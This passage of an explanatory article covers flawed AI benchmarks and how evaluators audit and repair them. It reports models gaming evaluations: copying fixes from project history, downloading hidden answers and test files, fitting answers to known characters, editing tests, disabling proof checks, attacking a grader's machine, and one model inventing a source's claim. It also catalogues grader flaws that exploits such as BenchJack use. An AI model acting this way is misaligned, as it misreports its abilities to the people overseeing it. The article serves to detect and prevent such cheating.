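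FrontierMath is a set of very difficult maths problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time the corrected version came out on 12 June, after human review, the proportion had grown to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, out of an original 350. Tier 4, the hardest group, was no worse than the others, with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed. The list does not separate wrong answers from other errors, so a perfect mathematician would not necessarily have scored 58%.

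Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), that the new version of FrontierMath showed a significant increase in AI maths capabilities. Some of this increase came from the corrections rather than from better models. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. But rankings can change a lot when a benchmark is revised. In one example from *Fantastic Bugs* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place.

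MMLU, an older benchmark, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates, based on experts' rechecking of part of the benchmark, that 6.49% of the questions contain errors. These errors can be mistaken for difficulty. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimates each question's difficulty from models' results, and its estimates are much higher for the questions those experts had flagged than for the rest.

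In a preprint from December 2026, Yue and Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder used agreement among models to look for more wrong official answers. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the official one. The official answer was wrong in all 63 cases the researchers could settle, and the models' answer was right in 61 of those. Experts had already caught 34 of the 63 errors.

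One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system made in China. The official answer is that both fall, but all 12 models answered that only net exports fall. The models are right, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

The method is precise but misses many errors. It caught only 34 of 85 wrong official answers that the earlier experts had corrected, or 40%. If it catches wrong official answers in general at the same rate, these 5,406 questions contain about 160, of which it found 63. Some models may give the wrong official answer because they saw it in training, and this contamination would hide the error.

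Agreement is also weaker evidence on harder questions or with weaker models, because models make many of the same mistakes. When two models in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) both got a question about an image wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers paired answers to different questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compares eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. On the hardest set, when all eight agreed, the shared answer was wrong 79% of the time, although some of the official answers there may be wrong too. A reviewer should treat agreement as a reason to check the question, not as proof that the shared answer is correct.

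Errors can also spread when people build one benchmark from another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces a wrong answer in JudgeBench, a test of LLM judges, to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The mistake arose when the question was converted to MMLU-Pro's format, and correcting it there would not correct the copy in JudgeBench.

### A solution the designers had not expected

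Sometimes the disagreement is about what should count as correct. In one scenario from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a customer wants to change a basic economy booking. The airline's rules forbid changes to such bookings, so the expected answer is a refusal. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model found that the rules let the customer upgrade to a higher cabin, where bookings could be changed. It upgraded the booking, then changed the flights, and the grader marked this as a failure.

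Anthropic called the solution legitimate in the announcement. But it called the behaviour loophole exploitation in the model's system card (its safety and capability report), in a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic also found that the model stopped doing this when the policy stated that the airline intended to block every way of making a change.

The behaviour lowered the model's score, so it was not reward hacking as defined earlier. I would call it a false failure if the task was meant to test whether the model can help a customer within the written rules. If it was meant to test whether the model respects what the airline wants, the failure was fair but the rules were badly written. The clearer policy makes refusal the right answer in either case.

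### The bias in auditing only failures

Several of these audits started with tasks that models had failed, or with questions where the models' answers differed from the official one. This finds false failures efficiently but misses unearned passes, so the corrections mostly raise scores.

Correcting only one kind of error can make a score less accurate. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 50 of the passes are unearned and 50 of the failures are correct work marked wrong. The errors cancel out, so its score of 80% is right. An auditor who checks only the failures will raise it to 90%.

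For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 recorded errors on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the question or its reference solution, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model. In one case, a formula-matching grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

On four of the six benchmarks, the audit covered only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs. One of these benchmarks was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions. The audit removed 86 of its 202 questions as faulty, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because the model had failed most of the removed questions. Its number of correct answers went from about 96 (47.3% of 202) to about 91 (78.7% of the remaining 116).

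That correction is right if the 86 questions were faulty, and Ansari and colleagues say that in many cases the model's answer was correct and the reference solution was wrong. But the questions the model passed did not get the same scrutiny. Some of them may also have been ambiguous or had wrong reference solutions, and removing those would have lowered the score.

One remedy is to audit some questions that models passed as well as those they failed. In *From Small to Large* (2026), an LLM auditor checked the official answers to 612 medical questions without knowing how any model had answered. The sample included all 107 questions that twelve models had missed and a random 60 that all twelve had solved. The published counts imply that the auditor's objections held up for at least 59 of the 107 but at most 6 of the 60. Removing every faulty question raised each model's score by two to three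 points and hardly changed the models' ranking.

These results support checking failures first in multiple-choice tests, where a pass requires matching the official answer. In programming evaluations, a pass may just mean that the tests checked too little, and an auditor has to read the passing code to find out.

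## How is a re-audit carried out, and how is a repair tested?

An auditor can read the passing code for a few dozen tasks, but Luo and colleagues had 3,810 passing transcripts. They used language models for most of the reading and checked a small sample by hand. They then repaired three tasks and tested whether the repairs held.

### From transcript to label

Luo and colleagues start with every attempt known to have received full credit. They leave out failed attempts, so their procedure can't find correct work that a grader rejected.

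A script first searches each transcript for signs of known flaws, such as use of the project's history, contact with outside websites, or access to files the grader depends on. If the model looked at the history, the script compares what the model saw with what it submitted. In one SWE-Bench Pro attempt, GPT-5.6 displayed the finished fix and then submitted code whose function and variable names overlapped 78% with those in the fix.

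These flags are only hints. An LLM judge reads every transcript, flagged or not, together with the grader's output and the submitted work. It labels each pass as legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation (deliberate reward hacking). The judge chooses legitimate unless it finds evidence for another label.

Another judge then tries to overturn the label. If the label was "legitimate", this judge looks for a violation without seeing the original verdict. If the label was "unearned", it sees the verdict and the reasoning and checks whether the evidence supports them. When the two judges disagree, a different model makes the final decision.

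This process changed about 300 labels, or 7.9%. That is a lot compared with the number of unearned passes, although Luo and colleagues describe disagreement as uncommon. If each task that a model passed counts once, only about 9% had a final label of unearned or violation. If most of the changes went the same way, the number of unearned passes could have been very different without the opposing judge.

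### When an unearned pass is also a violation

Luo and colleagues call a pass a violation only if the transcript gives direct evidence of three things:

- **Mechanism:** the model bypassed or manipulated the evaluation in some concrete way, or misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the model knowingly chose to do this. Acts that are deceptive in themselves need no separate proof.
- **Relevance to the grade:** the mechanism affected the grading or the submitted answer, or the model meant it to.

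In one violation, from SWE Atlas, the model was asked to write tests for an existing project. It found the project's own test file online, asked for the "verbatim" source, and reproduced details such as the expected values. The model committed the violation by downloading the file, its request for a verbatim copy showed intent, and the reproduced details made the violation relevant to the grade.

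In another violation, from Terminal-Bench 2.1, the user had told the model the first six characters of the correct answer. The model did a calculation using a constant it had made up, and the result began with those characters. Nothing in the task justified the constant, so the judges concluded that the model had fitted its answer to those characters.

A pass that lacks one of the conditions can still be unearned. In a task from MCP Atlas, the model fetched an article listing famous artworks and received only the opening words, but it claimed that the article directly stated that a certain work was number 17. The model probably made this up, but there was no evidence that it was targeting a weakness in the grader. In a SWE Atlas task, a model wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one that the rubric named. This looks like a mistake or a badly matched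 rubric rather than an exploit.

The unearned label also covers some passes that may have been earned. Luo and colleagues apply it when a model tries to game the evaluation and the harness blocks the attempt, even though the model may then have solved the task honestly. They also apply it to passes with edits spread over too many unrelated files, though they acknowledge that this alone doesn't show a pass was unearned.

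At least one of the published verdicts seems too harsh. Opus 4.5 noticed that a task's description conflicted with an existing test. It followed the description and disclosed that the test still failed. One judge called the pass unearned because the model had not resolved the conflict. The opposing judge called it legitimate, but the final label was "unearned". The opposing judge was probably right, because most people would want a programmer to follow the written instructions and disclose the conflict.

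CAISI can count a model's behavior as cheating even if the model didn't intend to cheat. NIST's *Background* to the center's guidance explains that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. CVE-Bench, for example, asks models to attack a server through a particular software vulnerability. GPT-4o instead took the server down by flooding it with random data, which CAISI counts as cheating. The model may have thought that any way of stopping the server was acceptable. If so, the pass would be unearned under Luo and colleagues' rules, but not a violation.

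### The human check

Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 transcripts and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate or unearned in 34 of them (87%). But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.25.

Kappa was low because nearly all the transcripts fell into one category. The published figures fit only one set of counts:

| | Milder annotator: unearned | Milder annotator: legitimate |
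|---|---|---|
| **Harsher annotator: unearned** | 33 | 5 |
| **Harsher annotator: legitimate** | 0 | 1 |

If the annotators had assigned labels at random, each using "unearned" as often as they actually did, they would have agreed about 83% of the time. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.872 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.25

so the annotators got about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

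Similar raw agreement can produce a much higher kappa. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, reports that two LLM judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. Its labels were more evenly spread, so chance agreement was only about 50%.

The annotators disagreed about which passes were honest. The milder one called six passes legitimate, and the harsher one agreed about only one of those. The counts matter here because lopsided categories can produce a low kappa even when annotators disagree about little.

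The judges' final labels matched the annotators' on all 31 transcripts where both annotators had chosen the same label out of three. This is encouraging, but a procedure with a 9% error rate would still match all 31 about 5% of the time. The comparison also leaves out the eight transcripts on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

Only one of the 31 sampled tasks was a legitimate pass. Across the whole audit, about 91% of passed tasks were labeled legitimate, so the sample almost certainly came mostly from passes that the judges had flagged. The sample is fair evidence that the judges are usually right when they flag a pass, but it gives almost no information about how many exploits they missed.

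To estimate that, someone has to read passes that the judges cleared. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling from every label, including transcripts in which the automated reviewer found nothing. Contributors to the guide include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and METR. It also recommends that people label the sample without seeing the automated labels, and that evaluators repeat the check whenever they change the judge model.

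The guide lists the right sample size as an open question. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen cleared passes and find no exploits, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all cleared passes contain one.

### What LLM judges get wrong

Human labels are still needed even with several judges. In *BAITBENCH*, people labelled a small set of deliberately difficult runs. The two LLM judges agreed on 23 of these, but their shared label matched the human label on only 18 of the 23. Agreement with the human labels would presumably be higher on ordinary runs.

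Judges can also differ in severity. *Incident-Arena* (2026) had four judges score the same 2,272 attempts. Their rankings of the attempts by suspiciousness agreed more than their labels did, and one judge, Astra, labelled many more attempts as suspicious than the others did. An evaluator could therefore use a judge to decide which transcripts people should read first, but shouldn't compare reward hacking rates from different judges.

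Some of the relevant evidence isn't in the transcript. For example, a model may edit a test file to try to pass, even though the harness restores the original file before grading. CAISI found several models doing this on SWE-bench Verified, and the edits never worked. A judge who sees only the model's actions can't tell whether the edit affected the score.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing evidence matters. Their software records what happens in the harness, including which files reach the grader and where the score comes from. They tested it on honest runs and on replays of known exploits. With these records, it was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict, compared with 36% for a detector that saw only the task, the transcript and the score.

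That comparison exaggerates the difference for ordinary audits, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which a verdict required evidence from the run. Their 96% also leaves out 18 of 144 runs for which the software gave no verdict, and counting those as errors lowers the figure to 84%. Still, the detector did worse than random guessing would on a yes-or-no question, so a transcript can be misleading on tasks like these.

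Records from the harness can't settle every case either. In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, a model must work out which records in a telecom dataset belong together. In one run, a model wrote a program to do this, while in another, a model downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both runs' output files reached the grader in the permitted way and got full credit. An auditor can only tell the runs apart by understanding what the downloaded files were.

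A judge also needs to know what the task was meant to test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025, reports that the center's LLM reviewers often misjudged security challenges, in which the secret string a model must find can be hidden in many ways. The reviewers became much more reliable when given the intended solution. They also had trouble telling from the transcript whether the attempt had passed, so CAISI began giving them the result.

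### Looking for exploits nobody has named

At Poolside, Adams and colleagues built LLM judges to detect the kinds of reward hacking they had already seen. They found these judges highly effective in early experiments but note that such judges can't catch new kinds of hacking. A judge also has no evidence to find if a model reproduces a fix it remembers from training without saying so.

Poolside therefore also has people and models continuously review samples of transcripts. The reviewing models found some of the exploits directly. Adams and colleagues report that small improvements to the human reviewers' tools helped them find many more problems. The team is also adding records of the model's network requests, which would fill some of the gaps in the transcripts.

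CAISI recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, which might flag every internet search or every successful solution that differs from the intended one. People then check the flags and refine the reviewer's instructions. Flagging every departure from the intended solution can catch an exploit that nobody has named, but it also flags many honest solutions, so people have a lot to read at first. CAISI keeps the human labels to test later versions of the reviewer against them.

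Luo and colleagues' judges read every pass, so they could in principle notice something new. But they choose from a list of categories and may put unfamiliar behaviour into the nearest one. This may partly explain Luo and colleagues' report that existing categories covered most of the newly exploited flaws. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category with a written explanation.

Reviewers can also miss an exploit if they read only the start and end of a transcript, as Dubois and colleagues suggest doing for some transcripts in order to cover more of them. This method is reasonable for spotting broken tools or early refusals, but it is a poor way to look for reward hacking. In the exploits that Zheng and colleagues studied, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%.

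### What a repair has to achieve

Once the judges have confirmed a violation, Luo and colleagues make the smallest change to the task that should block it. They then rebuild the task and repeat the recorded exploit. If the exploit no longer retrieves the protected information, they call this route closure.

Route closure doesn't show that the information is out of reach, because a model might get it some other way. So models also attempt the repaired task from scratch. If no attempt reaches the information by any route, the result counts as empirical channel closure. This result depends on which models are tested and how many attempts they get, and a stronger model might still reach the information.

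The repaired task must also still be solvable. Luo and colleagues check that the reference solution gets full credit, then look for an honest pass among the fresh attempts. The first check isn't enough because a finished solution can pass even if the repair removed something a model needs to produce one, such as the software packages that Dan and colleagues' network block made unavailable.

The same judges evaluate the new attempts and the original ones. If the repair blocks the exploit but no model passes legitimately, Luo and colleagues report the task as sealed but not yet ready for reuse.

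### Three repairs

In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Opus 4.7 had found the real fix in the project's history. A person and an automated system each repaired the task by removing the fix from the model's copy of the project. Under both repairs, the exploit failed when repeated, and fresh attempts produced legitimate passes.

The hard part was knowing what to change. The task's settings also contained a reference to the fix, but the harness never used that field, so deleting it would have had no effect. The automated repair also had to remove a pointer to a prebuilt copy of the environment so that the harness would build the cleaned version. Otherwise, models would have kept running in the old environment, and someone who checked only the edited files could have thought the task was fixed.

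Another repair concerned a task from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The model has to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot from files showing the shapes of its parts. Three models had downloaded existing descriptions from different places, so blocking one address would not have been enough. Luo and colleagues blocked all outside network access.

Each model then made three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed. In that attempt, Fable 5 wrote its own program to read the files, located the joints, and checked the results against other features of the parts. One of the failed attempts got all 12 rigid parts right but lost credit on a joint, which suggests that the task was hard but fair. One legitimate pass shows that the task can be solved, but it is far too little evidence to estimate how often these models can solve it.

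The remaining case, also from SWE-Bench Pro, shows why repeating the exploit isn't enough to test a repair. An early version of the automated repair removed the fix from the project's history, and the recorded exploit failed as expected. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the environment, and in seven fresh attempts, one model read it.

Luo and colleagues deleted the copy and ran the task again with two models. One attempt passed legitimately, and none reached the protected information. The rerun alone is weak evidence that the repair worked. If a model had a one-in-seven chance of finding such a copy, eight attempts would all miss it about 29% of the time, and it would take 20 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. Having found and removed the copy is a better reason for confidence.

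Luo and colleagues say that these are three tasks from two benchmarks, so the results don't show how often this kind of repair works. But even one failure shows that a repair can pass a replay and still leave the information exposed.

Zheng and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different kind of exploit. A model that had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically, received full credit for a file that switched off part of the checking. Rejecting any file that changes that setting would stop only one way of interfering with the check. Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluation should instead specify which things under the model's control may reach the grader.

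The best general protection depends on the evaluation. Zheng and colleagues estimate that, for four of the seven kinds of weakness they track, running the grader in a separate environment would have blocked the known exploits in 82–95% of the affected tasks. Blocking the network would have helped with only about 2%, because most of the exploits were local. For the robot task, however, the repair consisted only of blocking the network. No form of isolation helped when the grader tested too little or gave credit after an error.

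### Changing the rules as well as the environment

How much network access to allow depends on the task. CAISI found that models mostly used the internet to install software, and that in security challenges they also consulted documentation. It now runs coding evaluations offline but lets models install software and visit approved sites in security evaluations.

When evaluators can't block an exploit without also blocking honest work, they have to state in the instructions what is allowed. CAISI recommends stating all the rules that evaluators mean to enforce and no others. Its old instructions for CVE-Bench forbade models to look up additional details about the vulnerability, but CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the affected software's source code and study it, as a human researcher would. The new instructions allow this but still forbid looking up detailed analyses or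 ready-made attacks. They also warn that taking the server down by means other than the vulnerability counts as a failure.

CAISI's review system also produced fewer false alarms when CAISI added the clearer instructions to the transcripts. In an early version of the tasks in *Incident-Arena*, the developers left out the criteria for submitting an answer, and Claude Opus 5 attacked the machine running the grader instead of completing the task. The developers attribute this to their task design.

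A rule has little effect on the score unless someone enforces it. If violations are rare, CAISI suggests finding them in the transcripts and discarding those attempts. If they are common, it suggests adding to the grader an LLM judge that automatically fails any attempt that breaks a rule. The judge's mistakes would then affect the score directly, for example by failing an honest attempt. An evaluator therefore needs to test the judge beforehand on plenty of honest passes, and Luo and colleagues' human check included almost none.

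## Can holes be found before a model uses them?

Luo and colleagues began each of their three repairs with a transcript in which a model had already exploited the task. Designers can start earlier, by working through a checklist of known flaws or by telling a model to attack the evaluation. Both methods find real holes, but closing the holes without rejecting honest work is harder than finding them.

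### Checklists

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for evaluations in which a model acts in an environment, such as a website or a software project. It has two main conditions. The first, "task validity", is that a model should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability under test. The second, "outcome validity", is that the grader should give a pass if and only if the model completed the task. Under further items, developers should report the flaws they can't remove and estimate how much these affect the scores.

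Many of the items are simple. Developers should clear leftover data between tasks, keep reference solutions away from the model, and supply a program that solves each task to show it can be done. They should also look for odd results in early trials. If models keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On the airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks that the do-nothing agent passed were requests that the airline's rules forbid, and the grader checked only that the bookings had not changed.

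Other flaws lowered scores. OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section had stopped working because the websites had changed. This reduced one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 yes-or-no items, mostly about security. One item calls for designers to run an agent that gives only empty responses and investigate any task on which it scores above zero, which would have caught the τ-bench flaw.

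A designer can answer such questions in good faith and still miss a hole. The SWE-bench harness restores the original test files before grading, so its designers could reasonably say that a model can't tamper with the tests. But the harness keeps other files that the model adds, and Wang and colleagues show that one such file can change the reported result of every test. Someone also has to repeat the whole checklist for each new benchmark and revision.

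### Scoring without solving anything

To avoid that work, Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages. It first maps how the benchmark produces a score and where the grader relies on something the model can influence. It then scans the code and the individual tasks for eight classes of flaw drawn from past cases of reward hacking. Finally, it builds an exploit that aims for the highest possible score without solving any task.

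The last stage exists because a score is easier to check than a claim that code has a flaw. BenchJack must run the benchmark in the official way, and the exploit may use only information and actions a model would have in a normal run. However, BenchJack itself reads the grading code while it designs the exploit.

| Class of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The model and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same environment as the model's code |
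| The answers come with the task | NetArena, a test of network management, published 5,000 answers alongside the questions |
| The grader executes something the model wrote | AgentBench, a mixed set of tasks, can run a database answer as code |
| An LLM judge can mistake the answer for instructions | WebArena, a test of web browsing, doesn't mark off the answer from the rest of the judge's prompt |
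| The grader matches text too loosely | One long list of common answers passes many WebArena tasks |
| The grader's logic has a gap | MLE-bench, a test of machine learning engineering, doesn't record a failure if the scoring program crashes |
| The grader trusts a result the model could have written | FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark, reads the score from a file the model can change |
| The model has more permissions than it needs | One part of AgentBench has control over the machine that hosts it |

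BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It stayed below 90% only on AgentBench, where the tasks differ too much for one exploit to cover them all. It also reported 219 distinct flaws, but that total is less informative than the scores. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark is enough to make its score meaningless. The exploits also confirm only those flaws that they use.

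BenchJack showed that someone could fake benchmark scores, but it didn't predict how often models would do so or which hole they would use. It could pass nearly every Terminal-Bench task without doing the work, but most of the models that Luo and colleagues studied rarely exploited a later version of that benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models that often cheated mainly copied reference solutions, whereas BenchJack's exploit relied on the shared environment and on the grader's trust in the test output.

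### Why some benchmarks stayed open after a repair

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

Wang and colleagues put the four benchmarks that improved (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro) through three rounds of attack and repair. These rounds brought the hackable share below 10% on all four and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

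Wang and colleagues chose the four because the first patches to them had worked, so this result is weak evidence about the other six. BenchJack also did all the attacking, so zero means only that BenchJack could find nothing more. The loop included attacks and repairs but no check that honest solutions still passed, so a grader that failed every solution would also have reached zero.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to how well each benchmark separates the model from the grader. If the model and grader share an environment, the model can alter the tests, the program that runs them, or the file that holds the result. A patch may protect one of these, but the attacker moves on to another. Wang and colleagues therefore call such flaws "design choices to be undone" rather than bugs that a patch can fix.

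Moving the grader to a separate environment gives limited protection, because most programming tests have to run the model's code. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, grades in a separate environment but first copies the model's changes into it, so the changed code can still interfere with the tests.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) describes SplitBench, a framework that separates running the tests from judging the results. In one DeepSWE task, a model has to extend a small scripting language so that it can take every second letter of a word. One environment runs the model's version on "abcdef" and sends back the output. A trusted program elsewhere compares that output with the correct answer, "ace", to determine whether the attempt passes. Code that takes over the test environment can still send back a false answer, but the environment contains no copy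 of the correct one for it to send.

AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. Most of the other 22 tasks needed something like a running service or set a speed target. SplitBench agreed with the original graders on 98.7% of attempts, so the conversion seems to have changed little about how ordinary work is graded.

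Houlamy and colleagues then let hostile agents read all the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of the agents' completed attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests that the conversion had carried over from the original tasks, and none passed because of a flaw in SplitBench itself. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that isolation doesn't help when the grader tests too little.

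Another of the paper's comparisons is less useful. Of 429 attacks written during the conversion, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. But Houlamy and colleagues only included converted tasks that rejected the attacks written for them, so SplitBench's count had to be zero.

### Counting hackable tasks

BenchJack's exploits often worked on a whole benchmark at once, but attackers who can't see the grading code find a different kind of hole. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models attack 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They showed the models only each task's description and told them to pass without solving the task. An LLM judge then removed the passes that looked honest.

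The models hacked 323 of the tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and found no mistakes by the judge. If those 49 were typical, the judge was probably wrong about fewer than 6% of the tasks it called hackable.

Many tasks had several holes. In one, the model must set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by starting a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions. Blocking any one of these exploits leaves the others open. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which published the transcripts, notes that the exploits are harder to patch because they are specific to each task rather than to the harness.

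The 16% figure is less certain than the careful checking suggests. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rises from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. Both papers list the same attackers and the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the increase probably comes from how the researchers handled tasks that appear in more than one benchmark. By either count, a model could find holes in a large minority of tasks without seeing the grader.

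### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues use three models to repair such tasks. A hacker tries to pass without doing the work, a fixer changes the grader to block any exploit the hacker finds, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the solver passes. The hacker then attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds. The hacker can read the grading code, which helps it find holes that a stronger model might otherwise find first. Tasks that use the same grading code can share repairs.

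The researchers tried this on KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write programs for graphics processors and are scored by how much faster those programs run than a standard version. Gemini 3 Flash did the hacking and fixing, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro provided the test attacks. To save time, the researchers replaced the solver with a check that the reference solution still passed.

| State of the KernelBench grader | Known exploits that succeed | Other attacks that succeed | Honest attempts that pass |
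|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the researchers had the fixer relax two defences | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The failure in the middle row arose because the fixer had blocked a standard way of submitting custom code, one that the task's own instructions demonstrate. The reference solution doesn't use that method, so it kept passing while the grader rejected every honest attempt in the test. During one round, a fixer happened to test the method, found the problem and corrected it, but repairs shared from other tasks later overwrote the correction. After the researchers showed the fixer some of the rejected honest attempts, it relaxed the two defences responsible.

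The fall from 62% to 0% was measured with a fixed collection of attacks, which the researchers ran against each version of the grader, so Gemini 3.1 Pro could not adapt to the repairs. All the measurements cover one task, although the other tasks use the same grader. The loop's own hacker was also still finding new exploits when the run ended.

The improvement was smaller on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where the researchers used a model as the solver. After the repairs, known exploits succeeded 39% of the time, down from 50%, and attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised itself succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%. People had discovered the known exploits, and Zhong and colleagues say some required creative leaps that current models miss. A loop run by models may therefore protect better against other models than against ingenious people.

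The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though the loop had kept only changes that the solver could pass. One pass shows that at least one honest solution still works, but the changed task may now reject others. In a task that involved debugging a statistical program, the fixer added a test that compared part of the calculation with a reference. The test caught models that faked a successful run, but it also rejected honest solutions that had changed the formula in a reasonable way.

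### Can a weaker attacker protect against a stronger model?

Zeng and colleagues tested a revised loop in October 2026. The loop first moves the grader to a separate environment and passes on only the files the grader needs. To check each repair, a reviewer looks for changes to the task's requirements, the grader reruns known honest solutions, and a solver makes a fresh attempt.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Three stronger models then attacked the repaired tasks. The table gives the share of attempts by one of them, Claude Opus 5, that succeeded.

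| | Original | Grader moved | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with access to the grading code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that pass | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Unlike the KernelBench attacks in the earlier paper, these were new attempts against the repaired tasks. The results show that a weaker model can make a grader much harder for a stronger one to fool, with little effect on honest work, as long as the stronger model can't read the grader. Opus 5 still succeeded in most attempts when it could read the grading code. This matters for benchmarks with public graders, because a model may have seen the grader in training or be able to look it up.

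The weaker model seems to make up for its lack of ability by reading the grader. When Zeng and colleagues stopped the hacker from reading it, Opus 5's unaided attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time after all 15 rounds, not much less than the 30.1% achieved by moving the grader alone.

More rounds brought diminishing returns against attackers without help, whose success rate was 18.3% after two rounds, 13.1% after five and 12.1% after 15. The later rounds made more difference against attackers with the grading code, whose success rate fell from 72.9% to 63.1% between the fifth round and the last. The process cost about $1.45 per task in model use, an estimate that leaves out some of the checking.

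The checks on repairs were worthwhile. Without them, honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time. In one task, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known honest solutions but rejected a new one, because the repaired task no longer passed along a file that the new solution needed. The fixer added the file and kept its defences.

A task can still be easy to exploit when the loop stops. The loop may end after three failed attacks in a row, but an attacker who succeeds 30% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all three. On KernelBench, after repairs by GPT-5.6 Terra, Opus 5's success rate fell to zero when it had no help or was given known exploits, but it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts when given the grading code.

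In one KernelBench task, the loop made five repairs before its hacker gave up. The hacker first tampered with the saved correct answers, then read them, then altered the reference program. After the fixer had blocked all three, the hacker submitted a program that gave correct results when the grader checked them and worthless results when the grader timed it. The fixer made the grader check the timed results too. Every timed run had the same input, so the hacker's next program computed one correct result and reused it. The fixer then varied the inputs. It would have been hard to plan for this last hole before closing the previous one.

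Both versions of the loop also depend on a model being able to solve the task. The June version drops tasks that its solver can't complete in four attempts, which helped reduce an initial 100 Terminal-Bench tasks to 77. The October version accepts a repair only after the weaker model has solved the task honestly, so it can't safely repair tasks that are too hard for that model. Exploits distort scores the most on these hard tasks.

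### Searching in advance or reading transcripts

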